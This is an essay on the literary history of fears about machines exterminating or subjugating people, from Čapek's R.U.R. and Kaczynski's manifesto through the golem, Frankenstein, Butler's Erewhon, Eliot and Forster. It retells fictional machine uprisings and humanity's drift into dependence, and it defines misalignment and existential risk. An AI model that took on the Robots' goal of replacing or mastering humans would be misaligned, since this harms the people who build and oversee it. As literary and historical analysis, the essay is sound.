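# Fears of extermination and subjugation by intelligent machines, from Čapek's robots to Kaczynski and after

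## What was feared, and the stories that came before robots

The fear that intelligent machines will destroy or rule the people who built them is older than the computer. Novelists and playwrights have written about it since the 1860s and scientists since the middle of the twentieth century, and it now concerns researchers, campaigners and legislators as well. People have feared quite different things, and two examples written seventy-five years apart cover most of the range.

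In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920, a factory sells artificial workers called Robots all over the world. The Robots issue a handbill commanding their own kind to "kill all mankind," save the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people in a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995, imagined people handing control to machines without being attacked or ordered to. In his manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed, people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and people can no longer switch the machines off because they depend on them so much that doing so "would amount to suicide".

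Čapek's Robots carry out an extermination, meaning the killing or dying out of the human species because of its machines or their owners. Kaczynski's people live in subjugation, in which they survive but machines, or a system run by machines, decide how they live. Čapek's humans are killed in an uprising, in which machines deliberately turn on them, while Kaczynski's drift into dependence, handing over decisions step by step until they cannot take them back. Either route can lead to either outcome. An uprising could leave humans alive as slaves, and a population that relies on machines for its food could starve without anyone wishing it harm. Čapek's play also contains some drift into dependence. Shortly before the handbill reaches the factory, a scientist there admits that nobody has the courage to demand an end to production, because having Robots do the work is so convenient.

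Another possibility that recurs in this literature is that a small group of people will own machines that do exactly as they are told, and use them against everyone else. Kaczynski thought this would follow if humans kept control. A "tiny elite" would command the large systems of machines and no longer need the masses. It might kill them, lower their birth rate until they died out, or keep them as contented pets. Čapek also describes such a use of machines, in a newspaper report of Robot soldiers who have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. The distinction matters in practice because perfectly obedient machines would rule out an uprising but make the elite more dangerous.

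A few modern terms help connect these fears with present arguments. Artificial intelligence (AI) means both computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing software or planning a journey, and the field that builds them. The name dates from 1955, after Čapek's time. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. A badly specified or badly trained goal is enough to cause it, even in a system without malice or consciousness. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes extermination and irreversible subjugation. AI risk discourse is the research, advocacy and public argument about whether advanced AI could cause catastrophe or loss of human control, including arguments that the danger is exaggerated.

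### The golem

Jewish storytellers told of the golem, a servant that got out of hand, long before anyone wrote about thinking machines. A golem is a human figure shaped from earth or clay and brought to life with Hebrew letters and the names of God. The idea did not begin as a warning. Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopaedia article mostly by Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, traces it to an anecdote in the Talmud. The sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish mystics in Germany turned this into a ritual. They formed a figure from virgin soil and walked around it reciting combinations of letters, then walked the other way with the letters reversed to undo the work. The figure had no job to do, and Scholem took the rite to be an ecstatic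 experience that marked the end of a course of study.

In the fifteenth century, German Jews began to tell of golems that carried out tasks for their makers. The golem became dangerous in later tales about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583. In these, it grows from day to day until the household has reason to fear it. It can be stopped by rubbing out the first letter of *emet* ("truth"), which its maker has written on its forehead, to leave *met* ("dead").

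The best-known version of the golem legend, about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, is surprisingly recent. Scholem found no basis for it in Loew's life and thought that storytellers had moved the legend from Chelm to Prague in the second half of the eighteenth century. In *Golem Revival* (2008), the translator Curt Leviant dates its first appearance to the first third of the nineteenth century.

The Prague tales differ on what goes wrong. In I. L. Peretz's 1890 story, as Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* retells it, the golem flies into a rage, smashing buildings and uprooting trees until Loew pulls the magic word out of its mouth. Czech Center's *Robots and Golems Oh My Student Exhibit* partly blames the rabbi, who normally deactivated the golem for the Sabbath but once forgot. In the tale that opens The Jewish Chronicle's *The Golem has returned but now he's not so super*, the golem does as it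 is told. Loew's wife Pearl, busy before Passover, sends it to fetch water without telling it when to stop, and it keeps fetching water until the kitchen floods.

The flooded kitchen is a small example of misalignment. The golem did what Pearl said rather than what she wanted, without anger or ambition. But the only damage is a wet floor. Even the rampaging golems threaten a household or a ghetto, not humanity, and the rabbi can always stop them by removing a letter or a slip of parchment. The society Kaczynski describes can't stop its machines because it depends on them too much.

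One further strand of the legend matters for dating. EBSCO's *Golem (Jewish folklore)* presents as the traditional myth a golem that Loew made to protect Prague's Jews from persecution. According to Leviant, golems in the older tales did domestic chores and nothing more, until a Warsaw rabbi, Yudl Rosenberg, published a book of stories in 1909 and passed it off as the work of Loew's own son-in-law. Leviant probably overstates the break, since Peretz's golem was already guarding the ghetto in 1890. Still, the book that did most to spread the heroic golem, and that some readers continue to take for a document of Loew's own time, is only eleven years older than *R.U.R.*

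### Frankenstein's second creature

The threat to the whole species enters with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, a novel published anonymously in January 1818 in an edition of 500 copies. Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, makes a living being and abandons it in disgust. The creature, lonely and rejected by everyone it meets, murders Victor's young brother. It then promises that if Victor makes it a female companion, the pair will live in the wilderness, far from people. Victor agrees and sets up a laboratory on a remote Scottish island. He is well into the work before he thinks through its possible consequences one evening.

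Victor does not know what character the second creature will have, and she might be far more malignant than the first. Her mate has sworn to keep away from humans, but she has not, and as a reasoning being she might refuse to honor an agreement made before she existed. The two might also loathe each other, which would leave the first creature angrier than before. Victor's deciding fear is that even if they keep the bargain and leave Europe, they will want children, and then "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth" that could threaten the existence of the human species. He asks whether he has any right to endanger every later generation for his own peace, and he tears the unfinished body to pieces.

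One creature can kill only so many people, but a breeding population could compete with people indefinitely and endanger humanity as a whole. Victor argues that he cannot know whether the second creature will be evil, that the possible loss has no limit, and that the people who would bear it have no say. Present-day arguments about existential risk often take a similar form.

It also has the weaknesses of such arguments. Victor has no idea how likely any of this is, and one could object to almost anything on the basis of bare possibility. He does not consider making a companion who could not bear children. He also gives too little weight to the danger of refusing, although the creature has already killed. It responds by murdering his closest friend and, later, his bride. A reader may well think that the trouble began with the abandonment, not with the science. Shelley gave that view a prominent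 place in 1818 by taking her epigraph from Adam's complaint in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that he never asked his maker to create him. She dropped the epigraph from the 1831 edition. Her annotators at Marymount University point out that Victor looks more like a victim of fate than of his own pride in that edition.

### What the Luddites objected to

Shelley began her novel in 1816, the last year of the Luddite attacks on machinery, the most famous in English history. Machine-breakers and monster stories have little in common, though later writers have often treated them as expressions of one fear. The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England who, from 1811 to 1816, broke machines and sent threatening letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd.

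Their grievances varied by trade. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a sheet of fabric and sewn up. They did not object to the stocking frame itself, which dated from 1589 and which they worked for a living. The bands often smashed these employers' frames and left alone those of a neighbour who paid the customary rate. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that made their skill worthless. In Lancashire the targets included power looms. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812.

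The Luddites feared for their wages, their skills and the standing of their trade, and their opponents were employers. Nobody supposed that a loom might come to make decisions. If the Luddites anticipated any of the later scenarios, it was the one in which owners use machines against everyone else, but the resemblance is loose. A Nottingham hosier still needed workers and wanted to pay them less. The elite in Kaczynski's manifesto needs no workers, which would remove the Luddites' only source of bargaining power, their employers' need for labor.

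### Influence and resemblance

Resemblance alone cannot show that the many stories about manufactured servants, from the golem of Prague to the computer, influenced one another. Two writers may hit on the same plot because both have read a third, or because people who depend on servants tend to worry about them. Showing influence requires evidence that the later writer had encountered the earlier work, such as a record of reading, a citation, or testimony from the writer or someone who knew the writer.

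Such evidence of influence has limits. A person can read a book without changing their mind, and writers asked about their inspirations years later may give too neat an account. People may also have read different versions of the same work. Seton Hill University's *RUR* notes that Paul Selver's English version of Čapek's play merged two of the Robots into one and toned down the ending considerably, so English and Czech readers in the 1920s read somewhat different plays. A lack of evidence does not show that there was no influence.

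Some of these links are easy to establish. The title page of *Frankenstein* shows Shelley's debt to Milton. The golem is just as firmly linked to one real computer. The Weizmann Institute in Israel named a new machine after it at Scholem's suggestion, and the National Library of Israel recounts that he compared the two in a speech at the machine's dedication on 17 June 1965.

It is harder to establish whether the golem legend influenced Čapek. Jurij Murašov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation*, argues that the legend underlies *R.U.R.* The early Robots were shapeless giants, the jelly they are made from recalls the golem's clay, and the artificial servants turn on their makers, though in the play, unlike the legend, the servants win. Čapek certainly had the opportunity to encounter the story. Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem*, set in Prague, had been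 a great success during the war, and Paul Wegener's third golem film appeared in the same year as the play. This makes influence plausible, but none of this evidence is a statement by Čapek or a record of what he read. He did name a source for at least one character. In an interview quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, he described old Rossum, the inventor, as a typical representative of nineteenth-century scientific materialism, who wanted to make an artificial man to prove God unnecessary.

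## Machines as humanity's successors and keepers, 1863 to 1909

Samuel Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he suggested that machines might take humanity's place much as one species takes another's. He had got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he first explored the theory in an anonymous newspaper dialogue of 1862, in which one character defends Darwin and another attacks him. On 13 June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, as a letter signed "Cellarius".

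The golem and Frankenstein's creature were individuals who escaped their makers' control. Butler wrote about machines as a population, which could come to dominate humans without any one machine doing anything wrong.

### Butler's letter of 1863

The letter is short and full of jokes, but it contains an argument in four steps:

1. Machines vary, and people keep the useful ones. Butler traces all machinery back to the lever and proposes that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.
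2. Machines improve far faster than living things do. In particular, people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to serve machines as intellect has served humanity.
3. Humans are the machines' means of reproduction. People build them, fuel them, repair them and turn the dead ones into new ones, so the lack of reproductive organs does not hold machines back.
4. Machines will therefore overtake humans, who will become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man."

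Butler makes this last prospect sound rather pleasant. He writes that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs and cattle kindly, and that machines would do the same for us because they would need us. He adds that eating meat has done more for the happiness of animals than against it, which suggests he is not entirely serious. He then reverses himself and calls for immediate war to the death against every machine. He says that readers who object that this is impossible have proved that their servitude has already begun.

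Butler's argument is weakest between its first step and its last. If people keep machines because they are useful, selection should produce useful machines, not masters. His best answer is that a machine is more useful the less attention it needs, so people always have a reason to make themselves less necessary. This is plausible, but it is not enough to show that machines will become supreme, which Butler simply declares to be a question of time.

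Butler's comparison with domestic animals also offers less comfort than he pretends. In his account, machines would treat humans well because they depended on them, but he concedes that machines might eventually reproduce unaided, since people would like nothing better than a pair of steam engines that could breed. Machines would then lose their reason to be kind. Similarly, people kept far fewer horses after engines took over most of the animals' work during the following century.

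### The treatise in *Erewhon*

Butler expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his satirical novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872. In the novel, an English traveller crosses a mountain range into an unknown country whose people wrecked their more complicated machines some five hundred years earlier. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded them to do this. Three chapters present the treatise, beginning with "The Book of the Machines".

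The fictional treatise begins with consciousness. It argues that an observer who saw the earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust would have denied that it could ever produce a conscious being, and would have been wrong. The treatise then turns to plants. A flycatching plant closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the light. If such mechanical-looking behaviour involves some consciousness, the higher machines may have the germs of it too. If it involves none, and humans evolved from things without consciousness, then conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

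The author answers the objection that an engine has no will of its own by saying that an engine driver has hardly more, a comparison that lowers the human as much as it raises the machine. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line, and he obeys his employers because they supply his food and warmth.

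All of this shows at most that nobody can rule out conscious machines, not that they are coming. The author's argument about speed is stronger. He says he fears no existing machine, only how quickly machines are becoming something different. By his figures, conscious life has existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He therefore wants to destroy the most advanced machines while they are still harmless, because people may not be able to do it later.

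He then considers the objection that machines must always remain our inferiors, because they exist only to serve us and die out as soon as they stop being useful. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," and supports this with two arguments that have lasted better than the rest of the book.

One argument concerns competition. Animals improve because they struggle with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by building better machines and scrapping worse ones. Anyone who refuses falls behind, as a mill owner who keeps his old looms will lose trade to a rival who buys new ones. Butler's author talks as if the machines had planned this, rewarding those who advance them and punishing those who don't, but the argument works just as well if only people are competing.

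The other argument concerns dependence. The author says that people stripped of every tool and garment and all knowledge of mechanics would be extinct in six weeks. He also points out that steam power has allowed the population to grow, and that withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without growing any more food. Kaczynski later made much the same point about switching machines off. The treatise concludes that its author's country must accept a great deal of suffering now or be superseded later. It asks for the destruction of only the last three hundred years of improvements, whereas Butler in 1863 had called for the destruction of all machines.

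Butler also reuses the comparison with the horse and the dog, but now gives it to complacent people whom the author is trying to refute. They expect the change to be too gradual to shock anyone or lead to a clash, and they see no cause for worry as long as humans remain useful to the machines. The author has no real answer to them. Butler makes fun of him, since he has relied on evolution throughout, by having him say only that he shrinks from the thought of his descendants being surpassed as much as from the thought that his remote ancestors were anything but human.

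It convinces the Erewhonians anyway, and they agree to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that number after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists won with the most advanced weapons available, including several they invented during the fighting. By the time the traveller arrives, the surviving machines are kept in museums, and scholars study them much as English antiquarians study flint arrowheads.

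Only one Erewhonian writer made a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He held that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds the memory, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines cannot supplant humanity because they are part of it. But he feared that machines would shield weak people from competition until the human body withered into a useless remnant. He also noticed that the rich own more limbs than the poor and proposed classifying people by horsepower.

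The reply is a good answer to the idea of a rival species, but it does little to address dependence. People can lose control of something they think of as their own, and those who relied on steam power for food would go hungry if it failed, even if they considered it a limb.

### Whether Butler meant it

Several reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to ridicule Darwin. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler said he was sincerely sorry about this and had never meant to laugh at the theory. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's summary of the letter, he had only wanted to show how a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion. In a later letter, Butler promised Darwin a copy of the second edition, in which he had explained about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

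In the preface to that edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler professed deep admiration for Darwin and said his real target was a different book, one guilty of the "specious misuse of analogy". He would not name it but thought the hint sufficient. He almost certainly meant *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Bishop Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity.

These statements are good evidence that he did not believe machines were about to take over. His private remarks may carry less weight, because he was writing to a famous man whose good opinion he wanted, but he said much the same in public. The novel also supports this reading, since its narrator remarks in the next chapter that the Erewhonians readily sacrifice common sense to logic, and that they cut their own throats over machinery.

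In the preface of 1901, Butler recalled a second article for the New Zealand newspaper, which treated machines from a different point of view and became the basis of the passage about limbs. He wrote that this view eventually led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought quite sound. So if he sincerely held either of the two Erewhonian positions, it was probably the view of machines as limbs, which loses the argument in *Erewhon*.

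However, a parody of bad reasoning can still contain sound arguments. The claims about competition and about a population that cannot do without steam do not depend on any likeness between engines and animals, so a reader can accept both and still find the potato argument ridiculous. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, finds both satire and serious speculation in these chapters, which seems right. Later readers, including the mathematician Alan Turing and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, drew on the speculation, and the novelist Frank Herbert put a "Butlerian Jihad" against thinking machines into the history of his *Dune* novels.

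### Eliot's unconscious successors

If machines could replace humanity without being conscious, much of the Erewhonian treatise would be unnecessary. The novelist George Eliot explored that possibility seven years later in a comic dialogue, *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879). Its narrator, Theophrastus, watches a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones, and wonders whether creatures of steel will one day supersede us. His optimistic friend Trost replies that machines are limbs that extend the human body, that they need people to build and tend them, and that "when we cease, they cease."

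Theophrastus replies that Trost himself expects machines to need less and less tending. They might eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves, whether by design or by accident. Meanwhile, people with nothing left to do would grow feeble and have fewer children, and the clever few would wear out their nerves trying to keep up. Natural selection would then eliminate humans in favor of the machines, which would carry out processes as complicated as human language without being conscious of them. Theophrastus calls human consciousness an idle parasite on the course of events, and supposes that machines would work better without it.

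This is extermination through a drift into dependence. Humanity dies out although nothing attacks it, and its successors cannot know that it existed. For most human purposes this is a worse ending than Butler's, since his machines would at least enjoy perpetual calm. But the mechanism is thinly argued. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Theophrastus moves quickly from machine processes that nobody can describe to confident claims about what they must do to us. Small reads the piece as a parody of both alarm and optimism, in which neither man reasons well. Theophrastus admits at the end that nobody really holds the premises he has been arguing from.

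### Forster's Machine

In *The Machine Stops*, published in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, E. M. Forster drops the evolutionary argument and describes life in complete dependence on machines. He meant the story as "a counter-blast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells", the novelist who had imagined scientifically managed utopias (quoted in Temporary Culture, *E. M. Forster. The Eternal Moment. 1928*).

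When the story opens, the Machine provides everything. Everyone lives alone underground in a small hexagonal room. Vashti, a lecturer on music, has buttons for food, clothing, hot and cold baths, literature and her bed, and she talks to her several thousand acquaintances through tubes and a glowing plate. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants her to visit in person, but she doesn't understand why seeing him on the plate isn't enough.

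People have lost much of their physical ability. Vashti has no teeth or hair and can barely walk to the airship. When a passenger drops a book, he doesn't pick it up, because at home the floor would have raised it for him. Instead he feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they have failed. This weakness is partly deliberate, since the authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong. Knowledge declines too. A celebrated lecturer urges his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and to prefer those that have passed through as many minds as possible. The people who run the Machine understand their own parts of it better and better and their neighbours' parts less, until nobody alive understands the whole.

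People also come to worship the Machine. Each room contains a copy of the Book of the Machine, an instruction manual that says which button to press. Early in the story Vashti checks that nobody is watching and, half ashamed, kisses her copy three times. Some years later people pray to the Machine openly, though they avoid the word "religion" and still hold in theory that humans built it for their own use. Anyone who will not accept a minimum of this faith risks Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, where the air is believed to be deadly.

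Then the repairs begin to fail. Vashti hears gasping noises in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to see to it. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that personal complaints can reach it only through the Mending Apparatus committee. She comes to accept the noise as part of the tune, just as people get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater. They cannot get used to going without sleep, so they get angry when beds stop arriving all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The admission calms everyone. The lecturer suggests that after all the Machine has done for them, they should wait patiently for it to recover.

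The Machine does not recover. The air turns foul, the light dims, and then the communication system fails everywhere at once. The hum that everyone has heard since birth stops, and the silence itself kills thousands. Vashti opens her door on a tunnel full of people screaming for trains and for euthanasia. She finds Kuno, and before a falling airship breaks the city open and kills them both, he tells her that he has met exiles living in the mist and ferns on the surface. By his account, the species survives.

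No machine rebels in Forster's story, and the only rebellion it mentions was a human one, long before. The society that survived it expelled people to the surface and left their bones where they died, as a lesson. The closest thing to an attack by machines comes when Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. The long white worms of the Mending Apparatus drag him back, along with brushwood and ferns, as if clearing up a mess. Later the Machine wears out, and the people who could have mended it are dead. When the beds fail, the public wrongly decides that somebody must be meddling with the Machine.

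Forster arguably overstates the danger of specialised ignorance. Many large organisations run well even though no single person understands them, because the specialists talk to one another and somebody acts on complaints. Ignorance is fatal in the story only because the whole world depends on one system with no backup, fault reports are passed round in a circle, and people have learned to lower their expectations instead of insisting on repairs. A society that avoided those failures could probably live with a good deal of specialised ignorance.

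### Why nobody stops it

In his 1863 letter, Butler mostly blames appetite, saying that people like machines, keep improving them and will not give them up. That liking alone is not much of an obstacle to abandoning machines. *Erewhon* gives two better reasons. The first is that whoever stops first falls behind, which everyone could solve by agreeing to stop together. The second is that some people depend on steam power for food, and an agreement would not feed them. They would need a slow withdrawal, but the slower it is, the more chances there are for somebody to cheat.

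The Erewhonians overcame the first problem by force and lost half their population to the second. Butler also made their task easier by placing their country behind a mountain range, where no industrial neighbour could take advantage of the ban. Even so, the opponents of machinery had to use machines in the fighting.

Eliot's Theophrastus thinks the danger is hard to foresee. Each invention makes others possible and has more effects than its inventor expected, so a machine that can do without people might arrive before anyone has thought of forbidding it. By then, most of the people who might have objected would no longer be able to. He identifies no point at which a sensible person would have refused the next improvement.

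The people in Forster's story can no longer stop the Machine and can barely imagine doing so. The Erewhonians could choose to give up their engines because they still understood them and could manage without them, though with terrible hardship. Vashti and her friends do not understand the Machine and cannot live without it, so they can neither keep it running nor safely shut it down. Only the people it expelled are in a position to outlive it.

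## How humanity ends in Čapek's R.U.R., 1920 to 1921

The people in Forster's story die because a machine they depend on breaks down. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, people depend on robots that can also use guns. By the time the robots turn on their owners, humans have already stopped having children and are dying out.

The Prague publisher Aventinum printed 2,000 copies of the play in 1920. The National Theatre in Prague postponed its production until 25 January 1921, and an amateur company in Hradec Králové gave the first performance on 2 January.

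Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) compares three English texts with a 1923 copyright. All derive from Paul Selver's translation, and two also credit Nigel Playfair, who adapted it for the London stage. They differ from one another and from the Czech. The scholar Robert Philmus argued in 2001 that neither of the two he knew was really Selver's own work, and called the result "translation by committee." The most important cuts are in the last act.

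The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords, and Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining it. The MIT Press Reader traces it back to a Slavic root meaning "slave". The synopsis in the American acting edition translates the word as "worker", which leaves out the compulsion.

### What young Rossum left out

Harry Domin, the factory's director, tells a visitor how the Robots came about. In 1932 old Rossum, a physiologist on a remote island, discovered a substance that behaved like living matter although its chemistry was different. He set out to copy the entire human body, and after ten years he produced a man who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, thought it absurd to spend ten years making a man when nature does it faster. He shut the old man in a laboratory and went through human anatomy himself, looking for parts to remove.

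Young Rossum's reasoning was commercial. A man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for walks, none of which helps him weave or count. When Domin asks the visitor what sort of worker is best, she suggests the most honest and hard-working. He says it is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. Young Rossum therefore created the Robot by removing everything in man that did not contribute directly to work.

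Čapek's Robots are made of flesh. The factory has vats for livers and brains, a spinning mill for nerves and veins, and troughs that mix the paste for a thousand Robots at a time. Stepney, in *R.U.R. and the test of time*, notes that a modern reader would call them androids. Stepney also quotes a line from David Wyllie's 2006 translation, missing from the older English text, in which Domin compares the assembly room to a car factory. People soon pictured robots with metal limbs and cogwheels, which annoyed Čapek, who protested in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1935).

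A Robot has an excellent memory, lasts about twenty years and wants nothing. Domin's typist, Sulla, knows four languages and looks entirely human. When the visitor refuses to believe that Sulla is a Robot, Domin offers to have her cut open to prove it, and Sulla does not object.

Robots feel almost no pain, so they break their fingers in machinery without noticing, and the company's physiologist, Dr. Gall, is working on pain nerves to prevent this damage. Occasionally a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's cramp", treat it as a manufacturing fault and send the Robot to be ground up in the stamping mill, but the visitor thinks it is a sign of a soul. Either way, a few Robots were refusing to work years before anyone tried to make them more human.

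### What Domin wants

The visitor is Helena Glory, a president's twenty-one-year-old daughter, who has come on behalf of a Humanity League to liberate the Robots. She first mistakes the factory's managers for Robots and offers them the League's help. She delights them but doesn't persuade them. They see nothing to liberate, since a Robot with wages would have nothing it wanted to buy.

Busman, who runs the business side, tells her that a Robot costs 150 dollars fully dressed, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, food included. Prices have already fallen to a third of what they were, and he expects them to fall to a tenth within five years. He says any factory that does not buy Robots at once will go out of business.

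Alquist, the head of building, adds that all the workers in the world will then be unemployed. Domin agrees, but says that within ten years Robots will produce so much corn and cloth that things will have practically no price. Nobody will be poor or have to work, and people will live only to perfect themselves. When Alquist answers that there was some virtue in toil, Domin says that those who set out to transform the world cannot reckon with what is lost. In another printing of the Selver version, which Stepney quotes, he also concedes that terrible things may happen at first and that nobody can avoid them.

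Stepney thinks Alquist praises toil like somebody who would not have to do it all day, and that Domin is a visionary who discounts any harm done on the way. Stepney's economic objection is stronger. Cheap bread does not help people who have lost their wages until it is free, and Domin has no plan for the years before then.

Domin seems sincere. In the last hour of his life he says he never did an hour's work for the shareholders' dividends. He hated poverty and wanted to turn all of humanity into an aristocracy served by "millions of mechanical slaves." Alquist replies that the shareholders dream only of dividends. Both statements can be true, and the shareholders must approve any cut in production.

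### Guns for the Robots and no more births

Ten years later, Helena is married to Domin and still lives on the island. She reminds him how his plans went wrong. Workers in America revolted against the Robots and smashed them, and people gave the Robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then made Robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Domin says that he foresaw all this and that the troubles will pass.

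The American workers behave much as the Luddites did, but Robots, unlike stocking frames, can be armed. The first mass killings in the play are therefore ones that human beings order. Besides the slaughter of civilians in the Balkans, a newspaper reports that Robot infantry has fired on a rebellious crowd in Madrid, killing and wounding nine thousand. With the newspapers still in the room, Helena's old nurse, Nana, asks why the company goes on selling Robots as soldiers, and Helena answers that Domin cannot know what his customers will use them for.

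The same papers report another week without a single recorded birth anywhere. Gall tells Helena that with so many Robots about, people have become superfluous, and that one might almost think nature had taken offence. Nana calls the lack of births a punishment from God. Neither gives a mechanism, and Stepney lists the cause among the things Čapek leaves unexplained. Eliot's Theophrastus had offered reasons for a falling birth rate.

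Gall explains much more clearly why nobody acts. The universities petition the company to restrict output before humanity dies out, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad." Each buyer has a reason to keep buying, as Butler's mill owner had a reason to buy new looms. The MIT Press Reader observes that humanity is doomed before any Robot rebels. Even without an uprising, it would have died out with the youngest people then alive.

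### Helena's wish and Gall's experiment

The revolt also depends on a change to the Robots. Three years earlier, Helena asked Gall to give them souls. She feared and pitied them, and thought that if they were a little more human they would understand people better and could not hate them. Gall told her he could not create a soul but could alter its "physiological correlate." He secretly changed some physical details, chiefly irritability, in a few hundred Robots. He later insists he did it for his own satisfaction, as an experiment. Domin thinks he did it because he was in love with Helena, as all the managers are.

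One result is Radius, a Robot to whom Gall gave an exceptionally good brain. Helena placed him in the library to show the world that Robots were people's equals. He smashes the statues, refuses to work and asks to go to the stamping mill. He tells Helena that Robots can do everything, while humans only give orders. When she offers to have him put in charge of other Robots, he says he wants "to be master over people."

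Gall examines Radius. He pricks him with a needle, then describes the stamping mill and how much it will hurt. Radius trembles and sweats. Gall concludes that Radius did not have a cramp and is hardly a Robot any longer. Under the company's rules Radius should now go to the mill, but Helena has written a note to save him.

In *The Phenomenology of Robots*, Kinyon (1999) uses the Czech wording of this scene to argue that Radius is an egoist who speaks for the Robots in order to gain power. Czech verb endings usually make the pronoun unnecessary, and Radius omits it when he says that he wants no master, including "I" only when he says that he wants to be lord of humans. Kinyon compares him with the communist leaders whom Čapek accused in a 1924 essay of wanting power rather than wanting to help. This reading of his character is persuasive, but it does not refute his complaint, since the Robots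 do in fact do all the work. Čapek's 1924 essay was also hard on the bourgeoisie, which he thought could not or would not help either.

### The mail boat and the formula

News of the revolt reaches the island in pieces. Robots at Le Havre have founded an organisation and appealed to Robots everywhere. They have seized firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and the island has had no post for a week. Domin had seen signs of trouble six months earlier but did not stop or slow production. He ordered a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, in case the managers needed to escape, and now gives it to Helena as an anniversary present.

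Then the mail boat comes into view, exactly on time, and the managers celebrate with brandy. They reason that if the timetable still holds, human beings must have won. Hallemeier, who trains the Robots, declares the timetable greater than Homer and the whole of Kant. But the boat carries only bales of the handbill ordering the death of humanity. The managers had taken its punctuality as proof that people were still in charge, when it was the Robots who were keeping to the schedule.

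The handbill calls man an enemy, an outlaw and a parasite. In Selver's English translation, the handbill comes from the first "International" organisation of Robots, which sounds like a labour congress. Kinyon translates the Czech word that Selver renders as "International" as "racial".

The managers still think they have leverage, because Robots cannot reproduce and nobody can make new ones without old Rossum's manuscript. Domin had planned to put to sea with it and dictate terms within a month. But Robots have boarded the ship, the *Ultimus*, and Helena has burned both copies of the manuscript. She burned them that morning, after Gall told her that births had stopped and before anyone told her about the revolt. She hoped that if Robot production stopped, people would be needed again and would have children.

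Nobody else knows this yet, so the managers, among about thirty people left on the island, spend part of their last hour debating whether to sell the manuscript. Busman proposes to offer the Robots the secret in return for safe passage, and then to shell the factory from the ship and destroy the secret with it. Domin objects that this would be ungentlemanly and insists that any sale be honest, even though he fears that it may enslave mankind. Three of the others vote to sell, and Alquist leaves it to God. Domin then goes to fetch the manuscript and finds the safe empty.

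Busman instead tries to buy off the Robots with half a billion in notes and cheques. As he carries the money out to them, he touches the garden railing, which his colleagues have electrified to keep the Robots out, and dies. Soon afterwards the Robots take the power station, the lamp goes out, and they break in and kill everyone except Alquist. Earlier that afternoon Fabry, the chief engineer, had aimed at their leader, Radius, but Helena held Fabry's arm to stop him from shooting.

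Helena helps to make Radius, saves him twice and burns the formula, each time out of kindness. Stepney fairly complains that she is a silly young woman whom Čapek uses to get information across and to make rash decisions. But the fire did not cause the massacre, because the handbill had gone out before she lit it. The fire condemned the Robots and deprived the people on the island of the only thing they had to bargain with. Even that was of doubtful use, since Busman had pointed out that the Robots might simply find the manuscript.

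### The last man and the Robots' shortage

The Robots spare Alquist because, in Radius's words, he "works with his hands like the Robots." He is the only manager who lays bricks for pleasure. He had also been praying for God to destroy Domin's work and had refused to fire his revolver, but Radius doesn't care about either. Like young Rossum, the Robots judge people by whether they are useful for work.

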